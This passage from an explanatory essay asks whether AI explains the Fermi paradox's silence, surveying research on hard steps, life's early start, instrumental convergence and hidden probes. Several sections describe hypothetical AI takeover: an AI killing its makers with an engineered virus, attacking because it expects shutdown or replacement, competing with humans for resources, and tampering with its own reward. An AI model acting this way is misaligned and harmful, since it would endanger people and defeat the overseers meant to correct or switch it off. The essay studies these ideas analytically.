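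The fossils contribute less to these figures than they may seem to. They rule out very fast steps but, as in the example above, cannot distinguish slow steps from astronomically slow ones. The probability given to astronomically slow steps depends on the upper limit of 10<sup>19</sup> years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. They reply that a limit low enough to reverse the result would be unreasonable. For a three-step model to give even odds that an Earth-like planet has a better than one in ten chance of producing intelligent life, the limit on each step's average time would have to be about six billion years or less. Sandberg and Drexler worked on both this paper and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, and both results depend on considering extremely small probabilities, so they are not really independent evidence.

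### A history without hard steps

Geologists and biologists took little part in this debate for decades. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, since he found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed it. Mills and colleagues answer that the Earth itself caused the delay.

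Oxygen is the main example. The air held almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, which ruled out complex cells and animals. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably held enough for people for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Human intelligence arrived fairly soon after conditions first allowed it.

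Mills and colleagues also doubt that the candidate steps happened only once. Researchers usually judge how hard a step is by how often it happened, so they consider eyes, which evolved some forty times, easy to evolve and complex cells, which evolved once, hard. Mills and colleagues suggest that other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as unique. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

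A step may also have happened only once because the first species to take it prevented any repeat. New forms of life would have had to compete with established ones for food. The oxygen that living things released also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. They accept that a rise in oxygen might be unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. They also accept that nobody knows how typical the Earth's starting conditions are. Their account does not fully explain Carter's coincidence, because if the planet's chemistry set the pace, it is still unclear why that chemistry took about as long as the Sun will allow. They suggest that other planets may go through the same changes faster.

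Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen argument. They assumed that two late steps were impossible until there was enough oxygen, which made both steps appear to have happened much faster. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of intelligent life was below one in 10<sup>12</sup>. This is a partial answer at best, because the test keeps the same generous upper limit and does not consider whether the steps were unique. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which discusses the challenge, proposes two bottlenecks, the genetic code and symbolic language, that are close to the pair Carter first suggested.

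Kipping observes that the dispute also matters for the "grabby aliens" model of how civilisations spread, which assumes hard steps. The challenge weakens one argument that civilisations are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. If changes in the environment explain the dates, we can learn little from the dates about how hard the steps were. The steps could still have been very hard, and the chemistry of life's origin is as uncertain as before.

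### What life's early start shows

Life appeared on Earth soon after the oceans did, but this may be only weak evidence that life starts easily. Intelligence took about four billion years to follow. If that is normal, a planet where life started late would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. Observers would therefore find that life started early on their own planet even if early starts are rare.

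*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) calculates how much evidence remains after allowing for this. Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter. A recent study dates the last common ancestor of everything now alive to 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed, and the Earth will probably support life for a total of about 5.3 billion years. If life usually starts quickly, an early date is expected. If both life and intelligence are slow to arise, the chance of life starting within the first 0.2 billion years is about twice 0.2 divided by 5.3, or one in 13. The evidence therefore favours a quick start by 13 to 1. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) used the oldest secure fossils, which are 3.7 billion years old, and found odds of only about 3 to 1.

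This is a real challenge to the rarity reply. By a rough calculation, applying a factor of 13 to the estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* would cut the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 per cent to about 5 per cent, before accounting for the silence. But the factor shrinks if more hard steps had to follow the start of life. With four hard steps in all, life would have had to start early on almost any planet with observers, so the evidence favours a quick start by only about 7 to 1. Also, someone who initially thought a quick start a hundred times less likely than a slow one would still think it unlikely.

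Kipping cautions that the date of the common ancestor is new and may not hold up, and that the result applies only to planets like the Earth, which could themselves be rare. The result also concerns only the first step, the origin of life. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the possibility that life began almost at once, they still found that intelligence was probably rare.

Carter held that the existence of life on Earth is not evidence about how easily life begins, since we would find life on our own planet either way. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this misuses something we already knew. We should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose, and it was more probable if life begins easily. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) compares this to a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. We would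 still take that record as evidence about the coin, even though we already know it happened. But the two cases differ, because somebody would still have been there to record the coin landing tails, whereas nobody here would be asking the question if life had never begun on Earth.

The most recent analysis, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), counts everything an observer knows as evidence, while allowing that this evidence could have been different. It concludes that the early start of life on Earth does not rule out life being rare.

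### What would settle it

The most informative discovery would be life on Mars or an icy moon that had arisen independently of life on Earth, because it would remove the main source of uncertainty in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The independent origin is essential because rocks travel between Mars and Earth, so microbes with our genetic code might only show that life had moved from one to the other.

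How finding primitive life elsewhere would change our estimates of the later steps depends on how the steps are related. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) models three probabilities: that life begins, that it reaches our stage, and that it then spreads visibly. If the three are independent, such a discovery always lowers the expected value of the last, and so counts against every kind of expansion, including expansionist AI. The paper also considers probabilities that rise and fall together. In the extreme case where all three are equal, finding life elsewhere would raise the expected value of all three.

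The effect on the reply would depend on the kind of life found. Microbes on Mars would not change how unlikely complex cells and intelligence seem, and the reply works equally well if those steps are what make civilisations rare. Complex cells that had evolved independently of Earth's would weaken the reply more. Finding that Mars had long been habitable but never had life would strengthen it, because life's origin would seem less likely and the silence would be weaker evidence about AI.

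Evidence from the Earth could help too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that signs of life within five million years of the planet becoming habitable would rule out the origin of life being extremely unlikely. Signs of complex cells as early as three billion years ago, however, would still be compatible with their evolution taking over a trillion years on average. The model also predicts that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, are at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Earth, because otherwise nearly all observers would live near such stars, and we do not. Evidence that red dwarf planets suit complex life well would therefore count against the model.

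Telescopes may eventually test these ideas on planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect signs of life to be rare if the origin of life is a hard step. If photosynthesis is the hard step, many planets should have life but hardly any oxygen in their air, like the young Earth. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on planets old enough to have it.

Confirming even one such sign will be difficult. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) describes a long history of supposed signs of life that turned out to have other explanations, going back to 1906, when the *New York Times* announced life on Mars because of its "canals". Phosphine, a gas some scientists had proposed as a sign of life, is a recent example. Confirmation may require either a sign that only life could produce or strong independent reasons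 to think that life is common. Without either, a few disputed detections should hardly change anyone's view of how rare civilisations are.

Mills and colleagues also expect that, if there are no hard steps, technosignatures will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If astronomers found oxygen-rich planets everywhere but no trace of technology, rarity could explain the silence only if complex life hardly ever produces a technological species. Otherwise, the explanation would have to be what such species, or their machines, do next.

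## The reply that AI may end civilisations without spreading

Even if civilisations are common, AI could explain why we see none if it ends them and then does not spread. This takes more explaining than an ordinary extinction, because both the makers and their machines must fail to spread. The machines might perish too, in a war fought with AI weapons or in a takeover that wrecks the industry they run on. Or they might survive but never seek more resources than they already have.

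### Machines that perish with their makers

The best-known version of this reply is by the astronomer Garrett (2024), whose paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* suggests that AI usually causes civilisations to collapse within 200 years. Rival groups would weaponise AI well before it became superintelligent, and machines that make military decisions very quickly could escalate a conflict into an unintended nuclear war. Garrett thinks such a war could end both living and artificial civilisations. If a superintelligence did emerge, it would no longer need its makers and might kill them, for instance with an engineered virus.

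Settling several planets would offer some protection, but Garrett expects every civilisation to develop AI before it can do so. AI is mostly a computing problem, whereas spaceflight must overcome limits on energy and materials and the harsh conditions of space.

Garrett then puts a lifetime of 100 to 200 years into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other factors, one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, so only one or two exist at any time, and radio telescopes could easily miss so few.

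This reply may explain the lack of signals, but it doesn't explain why nothing has arrived. If one civilisation arose each century, there would be ten million in a billion years. For even a one in twenty chance that none of them produced an expander, each one's chance of doing so would have to be less than about three in ten million. Civilisations being short-lived doesn't explain the absence either, because their machines could outlast them.

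Only the war explains why the machines disappear too. An AI that killed its makers with a virus would still have their power stations and factories. Garrett remarks that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but does not explain what stops the surviving machines from spreading. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises this problem, and one reader found it illogical that AI would help its makers explore space but never explore it alone.

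A war would also have to leave almost no survivors to prevent expansion permanently. If a few thousand people survived, their descendants might rebuild within some tens of thousands of years, a very short time compared with the age of the galaxy, and would then have another chance to build machines that spread.

Bailey relies on competition instead of war. An advanced AI would in effect be a second intelligent species on its planet, and the last time humans shared Earth with another intelligent species, the Neanderthals, that species disappeared. Bailey thinks climate change is too slow to be the filter, because an intelligent species would have time to respond. Bailey also considers nuclear weapons unlikely, because humanity has lived with them for decades. AI is harder to control, and instrumental convergence would make it compete with its makers for resources.

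But an AI that competes for resources should keep doing so after it wins. Bailey accepts this, and imagines machines moving through the cosmos, wiping out living competitors that reveal themselves. This could explain why we don't hear from living civilisations, but it makes the absence of machines more puzzling. Bailey adds that finding alien machines with no sign of living makers would support the idea that AI is the Great Filter. If those machines had spread between the stars, though, they would have passed through the filter as Hanson defines it.

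An AI could also destroy itself by taking over too early. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and at first all of these depend on the makers' labour. If an AI killed everyone before it had robots to replace them, it would run only until its hardware failed. An AI able to defeat a whole civilisation would have to overlook the fact that it still needed one. It might also attack despite knowing this, if it expected its makers to shut it down or a rival to replace it. This could plausibly happen on some planets. For it to happen on nearly all of them, AI would almost always have to attack after it became able to kill its makers but before it could do without them.

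### Machines that survive and stay at home

A surviving AI might have a goal that it can finish. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. But such an AI has no reason to kill its makers either. For the reply to work, the AI's goal must be demanding enough to make it overthrow a civilisation but modest enough to leave it content with one planet.

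The AI might also tamper with its own reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple program that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. A far more capable system might seize control of whatever delivers its reward and set the reward to the maximum. If reaching the maximum once is enough, the AI has nothing left to do. If it wants the reward to continue for as long as possible, it needs energy, spare parts and protection, and other stars could supply all three long after its own star had died.

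An AI might also care too little about the future to wait for the gains from distant stars. Bostrom considered an AI that discounts future gains at a steady rate, and argued that it would not necessarily stop expanding, because the resources needed to send a probe far in the future would also count for less today. Its decision would depend mainly on how long each probe takes to return more resources than it used. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that sending a ten-kilogram probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 10<sup>15</sup> joules. A star like the Sun gives off more than ten billion times as much energy every second.

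Suppose the probe takes 44 years to reach the nearest such star and needs another century to build solar collectors there. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, energy gained then is worth about a thousandth as much as energy now, but the probe is still well worth sending. An AI whose concern for the future halved every year would not send it. Impatience therefore has to be extreme to stop an AI from spreading.

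Finally, an AI might prefer to be switched off. That would explain why it doesn't spread, but it would need a reason to kill its makers first, perhaps because they kept switching it back on. If the makers survived, they would probably change the design and try again. They would probably also redesign an AI that only stimulates its own reward, since it would be of little use to them. These faults can end a civilisation only if they appear after its members have lost control, or if they cause the loss of control.

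### Whether AI systems would want more

The main objection to the idea that AI would not spread is instrumental convergence. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) illustrates it with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, so it has reason to acquire computers and the money to buy them. It would also be safer with copies of itself in many places. Omohundro points out that most resources are in space and that whoever reaches them first can keep others out, so such a system has reason to explore space quickly.

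Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided the universe into regions and supposed that an AI cares about what happens in only some of them. Resources gathered in one region can be used in another. Suppose the AI can act in a region it doesn't care about and eventually get back at least as many resources as it used, as with solar panels. This can't make its plans elsewhere any worse, and will improve them if the extra resources allow something that was impossible before. The AI will therefore take the resources unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. Space travel fits the model too, since the AI uses resources to reach new regions where it can gather more.

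Critics accept that resources are useful but doubt that AI systems will therefore pursue them. Bostrom's original statement moves directly from the first claim to the second. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, Thorstad says that money from robbing a bank would be useful to him, but he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that even an AI that seeks some power need not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step, arguing that standard accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal do not support dangerous convergence.

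Gallow also tested the thesis formally by imagining a superintelligence whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He found that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. But he did not find better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources or promote its own survival. To the objection that resources are valuable because they give an agent more choices later, Gallow replies that acquiring resources and gaining choices can overlap in a particular decision but are not the same thing.

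The best-known mathematical argument on the other side is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an AI can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it values these outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Switching off comes first in only two of the six possible orders, and entering one of the rooms comes first in the other four. They proved more generally that when one choice keeps more options open than another, it is best under at least as many rearrangements of the AI's values. They conjectured that such systems would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

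Thorstad argues that counting rearrangements tells us little about real systems. If the "off" state were replaced by a large network of harmless states in which the AI could only count sheep, the same theorem would imply that most AIs would go there and stay. A sensible AI might treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also compares an AI's values to those of a person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. We can swap the two values on paper, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber. An AI's values likewise depend on its training.

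Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results, and proves that agents with random goals tend to favour power under several definitions of this kind. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives more power.

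An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates one of his proofs. An AI can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent and leave the rest at about 8 per cent each. If every outcome but one would meet its goal, it should rule out that one, which makes success certain. If only one outcome would meet its goal, it should raise the chance of that outcome, because ruling out another would give it only an 11 per cent chance of success. So we can't predict which choice an AI will make without knowing something about its goals.

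Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that has already defeated its makers is much closer to this position than one that shares a planet with people, companies and other machines. It has no rivals nearby, and building new probes would use almost none of its resources. Tarsney allows for exceptions, such as an AI that can already expect nearly everything it wants. The reply depends on an AI of this kind, but that AI would have to be dissatisfied enough to take over its planet and then want little beyond what it found there.

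The critics therefore support the reply less than they may seem to. Most of them doubt that AI would seek power over its makers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want some power but not enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors. If that is right, AI is less likely to expand, but also less likely to end civilisations. The critics' conclusion is also too weak to explain the silence. Gallow does not find better than even odds, which matters a great deal to someone asking whether catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence. But where civilisations are common, even a small minority of AIs that expanded would have broken the silence.

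One of the criticisms is also a reason to doubt that an AI would stay on its planet. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If so, an AI that is content with its planet today has less reason to make sure it stays content, and over a billion years it might come to want something else.

### One explanation for every civilisation

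Hart argued that aliens' habits cannot explain the silence. Even if the inhabitants of Vega III had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC, their descendants might have been interested a thousand years later, and so might the inhabitants of Procyon IV. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that might suit one culture to every culture in the galaxy. They add that supposing there were only a few civilisations to explain does not help, since that amounts to saying that civilisations are rare.

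Machines that perish with their makers avoid part of this objection, because they cannot start expanding later. Machines that survive but stay at home would have to keep doing so for as long as they exist. Both explanations still have to hold across many civilisations.

In June 2026 the researcher Gavin Leech gave probabilities of 20, 5 and 2 per cent to three ways in which AI might leave the sky quiet, and described the numbers as made up. Together they give a civilisation a 27 per cent chance of staying quiet. If there are *n* civilisations and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.27<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls quickly as *n* grows. If one shared cause determines every outcome, the chance remains 27 per cent however many civilisations there are.

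| Civilisations | All quiet, if independent | All quiet, if one cause settles every case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 27% |

Even a small chance of a shared cause makes silence much more likely. Suppose you think it 90 per cent likely that the fates of ten civilisations are independent and 10 per cent likely that one cause determines them all. The probability of silence is then about 2.7 per cent, roughly 13,000 times what it would be if you were certain of independence. If you also knew that the ten civilisations had existed, you would be almost sure, given the silence, that a shared cause had kept them all quiet. Humanity's AI would then probably stay quiet too, which would not be reassuring if the reason were that it had destroyed itself and us.

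So the reply depends on finding a cause that civilisations could share. An obstacle to interstellar travel would qualify, but it would explain the silence whether or not AI was dangerous. Garrett's claim that AI develops faster than spaceflight could also hold widely, since it rests on the nature of the two technologies and not on human politics. But it only means that civilisations everywhere would face the danger while still confined to one planet. They could still differ in whether they then fought a war and whether any machines survived it.

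Reward tampering is a better candidate, because it could happen in civilisations with nothing else in common if any sufficiently capable system that learns from rewards eventually takes control of its rewards. But nobody has shown that every such system would do this, or that an AI that did would have no use for more energy. Different civilisations' AIs are much less likely to share goals that can be finished, because those goals depend on what their makers asked for.

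Ivliev discusses a proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations will increasingly leave large decisions to AI. If the main reasons to settle the galaxy are prestige or romance, a rational AI may see no point in it. But what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and Ivliev answers that an AI could have practical reasons to expand, such as scientific observation or keeping copies of its knowledge safe from a local disaster. Expansion would also take little energy, since a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light needs only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Ivliev expects such an expansion to be hard to see, which would explain the silence differently.

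*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that machines never become conscious but remain tools, and do not carry on once their makers' populations dwindle to nothing. This could hold for every civilisation if consciousness requires something that machines cannot have. But a self-replicating probe doesn't need to be conscious to follow its instructions, any more than a bacterium does. The paper's argument that machines will not become conscious also rests partly on our not seeing them colonise the universe, so their absence cannot count as independent support for the idea.

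The silence may have no single cause. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) points out that a filter of the usual kind would have to work with near certainty throughout the universe, and suggests that the silence reflects the general odds of surviving in a dangerous place. Many moderate dangers can have the same effect as one enormous one. If life had to pass forty obstacles, with an even chance at each, it would get past them all on only about one planet in a trillion. But if most of those obstacles come before a species can build AI, civilisations are rare. Obstacles that come afterwards have to stop the machines as well as their makers, and a machine with copies around many stars would be very hard to destroy.

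## The reply that expanding machines may be hidden

Machines with copies around many stars might still exist without our noticing them. They might use very few resources, be waiting, or fear one another, or one of them might keep the rest in check. Each of these explanations has to account for both why we can't see the machines from far away and why the Solar System looks as though nobody ever came.

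### Machines that need very little

Ivliev argues that everything changes once AI can run and extend an industry in space with little help from living workers. Humanity might get there in 50 to 200 years, by an estimate that Ivliev admits is rough. After that, probes to other stars are cheap insurance. If *p* is the chance that a disaster destroys a civilisation confined to one system, *V* the value it places on surviving and *c* the cost of sending backups elsewhere, the backups are worth sending when

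*pV* > *c*

Small probes take so little energy to launch that almost anyone who cares about surviving will send them as a precaution. The inequality is less exact than it looks, because nothing fixes the units of *V*, but its conclusion is sound.

About ten thousand star systems lie within a hundred light years, so launching one probe a year would reach them all with ten thousand years of launches. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Ivliev expects them to be small, dormant most of the time and strictly limited in how often they copy themselves, since uncontrolled copying would endanger whoever started it. They would not need to dismantle planets or enclose stars. We should therefore look for small dead objects on the Moon, among the asteroids or in stable orbits, rather than for waste heat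 across a whole galaxy.

Yet Ivliev does not conclude that the probes are here. The silence could mean that no old civilisation with this ability arose close enough to reach us, that such civilisations spread much more thinly than expected, that their probes have escaped detection, or that all of them object to sending even quiet probes. Ivliev calls the first of these the cleanest explanation, because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to keep the same secret or show the same restraint. If, as Ivliev suggests, the hard part is reaching self-sustaining industry in space, with the control of AI among the difficulties, the filter would be a late one.

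This idea also applies to only some expanding machines. Ivliev's probes are quiet because their job is to preserve life and knowledge, and a few archives around each star are enough for that. A machine whose goal always benefits from more matter could build the same probes, but would have no reason to stop at archives.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Even an expansionist machine might stay quiet if its resources would be far more useful later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that early civilisations have already spread, secured their territory and gone dormant until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

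It rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is a constant of nature and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero, so the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules. In roughly 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled this radiation to its final temperature, and the minimum will be about 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller. By this reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now. Computers can avoid most erasures by using reversible steps, but correcting errors always requires some, so the lower minimum would matter to any civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible.

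A sleeping civilisation would give off little energy, but it should still prevent losses when doing so would use less than it saves. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it could tolerate letting stars burn, because a star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass. Much more is lost when colliding galaxies throw matter out into space, and when the expansion of the universe carries clusters of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A civilisation that wanted to keep as much mass as possible would be moving galaxies, and we would see it. Since we don't, Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers near us either have no ambitions beyond their own galaxy or its neighbours, or don't mind if their distant parts lose contact.

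Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the hypothesis rests on incorrect physics. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer's memory. The temperature of space determines how much energy this takes only if the disorder has to go into space, and it can go into other matter instead. The scarce resource is negentropy, which measures how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature.

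Heat flowing from a hot block to a cold block can drive an engine, and the engine can clear the memory by pushing its disorder into the colder block. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased by then depends on how far out of balance the blocks were at the start, not on the temperature of space. The universe is full of such imbalances today, so waiting to use them gains nothing.

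Waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it until it is all at the same temperature. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in a box and use the box as a new cold block. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling of the universe as another reason to seize as much of it as possible. They add that the same reasoning applies beyond computing, to a civilisation that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, such as into galaxy-sized works of art. Making paperclips would be another example.

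The stars we can see are a problem for the hypothesis that expanding machines are hidden. A star loses little mass by shining, but it uses up the temperature difference between itself and cold space, which a patient civilisation would want to save.

Sandberg confirmed that the rebuttal summarises the argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not seem to have published an answer. The nearest thing to one is a mailing-list exchange from 2014, before their paper, in which Sandberg asked whether making a bit of negentropy doesn't itself take *kT* ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. Hanson (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, answered that energy is conserved, so it is never used up. Free energy, the part that can still do work, does run out, and it is a form of negentropy. The 2017 paper accepts that a store of order could be used for erasures in place of energy, but assumes that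 building one would take work unless it occurred naturally. Every star is a natural store of this kind, so the rebuttal seems right. The rebuttal does warn that its simple model leaves out features of an expanding universe which might undermine both sides' arguments.

Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* concedes that slow computers use less negentropy per step. That is a reason to run slowly, but also to start at once. Anyone who lay dormant with a large store of resources would also have to guard it against theft.

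### Hunters and hiding

Fear is a simpler reason for keeping quiet. In the "dark forest" argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, a civilisation that finds a neighbour can never be sure the neighbour is harmless, so the safe course is to strike at once. The civilisations that last are those that stay hidden. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) distinguishes this from the berserker hypothesis, in which one civilisation sends probes to destroy possible rivals before they become dangerous. The paper offers a motive for both. A ship moving at almost the speed of light can hardly swerve, so an enemy could wreck it by scattering debris in its path, and a civilisation living aboard such ships would have good reason to fear newcomers.

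Striking first may be less safe than it seems. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers an agent that has found a neighbour it knows will attack it at every opportunity. With Dam's illustrative odds, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 of the next three rounds if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen observer might punish an attack or help an agent that held back. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the agent puts the chance of any unseen party acting at 44.5 per cent or less. With two hundred later rounds, that limit drops to 3.9 per cent.

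Above the limit, the right choice depends on what the watchers would do, and the dark forest hypothesis assumes that there are many watchers. Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every course of action, unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it. Karim Jebari and a co-author, whose work Dam discusses, had made the related argument that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something keeps them from attacking.

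The berserker version needs only one aggressor. In *The 'Great Silence'*, an early catalogue of explanations for the missing aliens, Brin (1983) supposed that most species send out friendly probes but that one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, is paranoid and sends probes armed with bombs to home in on any unfamiliar radio source. Brin wrote that "it need only happen once" for this to become the galaxy's normal state (quoted in IFLScience). He noted that the idea fits the facts well, since life and intelligence can be common and star travel easy if every new civilisation dies soon after it discovers radio.

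Our survival is a difficulty for the idea of hidden hunters. Humans have been broadcasting for about a century, so any hunter within fifty light years has had time to detect us and send something back at nearly the speed of light. That region holds more than a thousand star systems. Either it contains no hunters, or they cannot detect signals as weak as ours. A patrol with gaps that large would be a poor way to stop a civilisation that, on Ivliev's estimate, might launch its own probes in a century or two.

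It is also odd that hidden machines would wait for radio. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that observers could have detected life on Earth for billions of years. A machine determined to have no rivals could have sterilised the planet when it held only microbes. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to analyse deadly probes in *Hunters in the dark*. Their later paper with Ćirković cites that work when it observes that the simplest way to control young civilisations is to stop them from emerging, which our existence shows did not happen on Earth.

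Hanson (2015), in *Beware general visible prey*, doubts that probes built to hide and kill rivals would keep doing only that. Eventually they would have killed every rival in a region, and some of them would try growing quickly instead of hiding. Once that succeeded on a large enough scale, the remaining hidden probes could hardly stop it. The first builders might have failed to foresee this, but Hanson thinks that is too unlikely to explain much of the Great Filter.

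Hanson worried more about predation within a single solar system. Prey usually become harder to catch as they grow scarce, which saves some of them and, in the end, the predators. Better telescopes and faster travel could remove that protection. If everyone could see and reach everything worth taking, a fight over resources might strip the whole system. The resulting silence would come from collapse rather than hiding, and the collapse would have to happen before anybody reached another star. But the same surveillance would make hiding difficult, which is a problem for the dark forest. Dam assumes that anything able to act takes up space and gives off at least a little heat, so nobody can become completely undetectable.

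### Probes that eat probes

Copying errors, as well as fear, might keep the number of probes low. Any copy could contain an error, and some errors might produce probes that no longer recognise the others as their own kind and break them up for parts. If these predators multiplied, they might thin the population until we had little chance of noticing it.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with a simulation of 500 stars. The numbers of predator and prey probes at each star followed the equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits, and both kinds travelled to neighbouring stars. After a few hundred million years the populations usually stabilised or kept oscillating, with plenty of prey left. In one run, the equations balanced at about a thousand prey around each star, a twentieth of what the star could support. Removing 95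 per cent of the probes does little to explain why we see none if the survivors are spread over every star.

An earlier paper, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), had reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. The original probes spread outward in all directions as fast as they can. A predator appears later, at one point behind the front, and must also stop to copy itself, so it never catches up with all of them.

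Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a mistake in Forgan's model that weakens the idea that predatory probes could keep the galaxy quiet. Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey, but a mutant probe could presumably still build copies from asteroids. When Chen and colleagues added this to the equations, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have, leaving the galaxy just as full. The exception is a mutant that can feed only on other probes. Such mutants might be more likely if a design linked a probe's consumption to its ability to recognise its own kind, but the galaxy would stay quiet only if probes everywhere had this same unlucky design.

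### One machine that polices the rest

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested the zoo hypothesis, that others know about us and deliberately leave us alone. They might think us too primitive, consider interference dangerous or find us interesting to study. Brin's gentler version, quoted in Science Frontiers, compares the silence to that of a nursery where adults keep their voices down.

Crawford thinks that if the galaxy is full of technology, the most plausible reason we haven't seen any is that it is deliberately hidden. This leaves "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have always been very rare, and Crawford leans towards the latter. The zoo hypothesis runs into the monocultural fallacy if there are many independent civilisations, since all of them would have to follow the same policy of concealment.

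A single dominant power could enforce the rules, but civilisations may not last long enough for one to emerge. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) concludes that this would require at least one early civilisation to survive for an extremely long time. In the simple model of *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), civilisations that last less than a million years form several separate groups, and even one very old member can't unite them. They form a single group only if all of them last much longer than that and arise at about the same time. Otherwise, a neighbouring group could ignore the rules.

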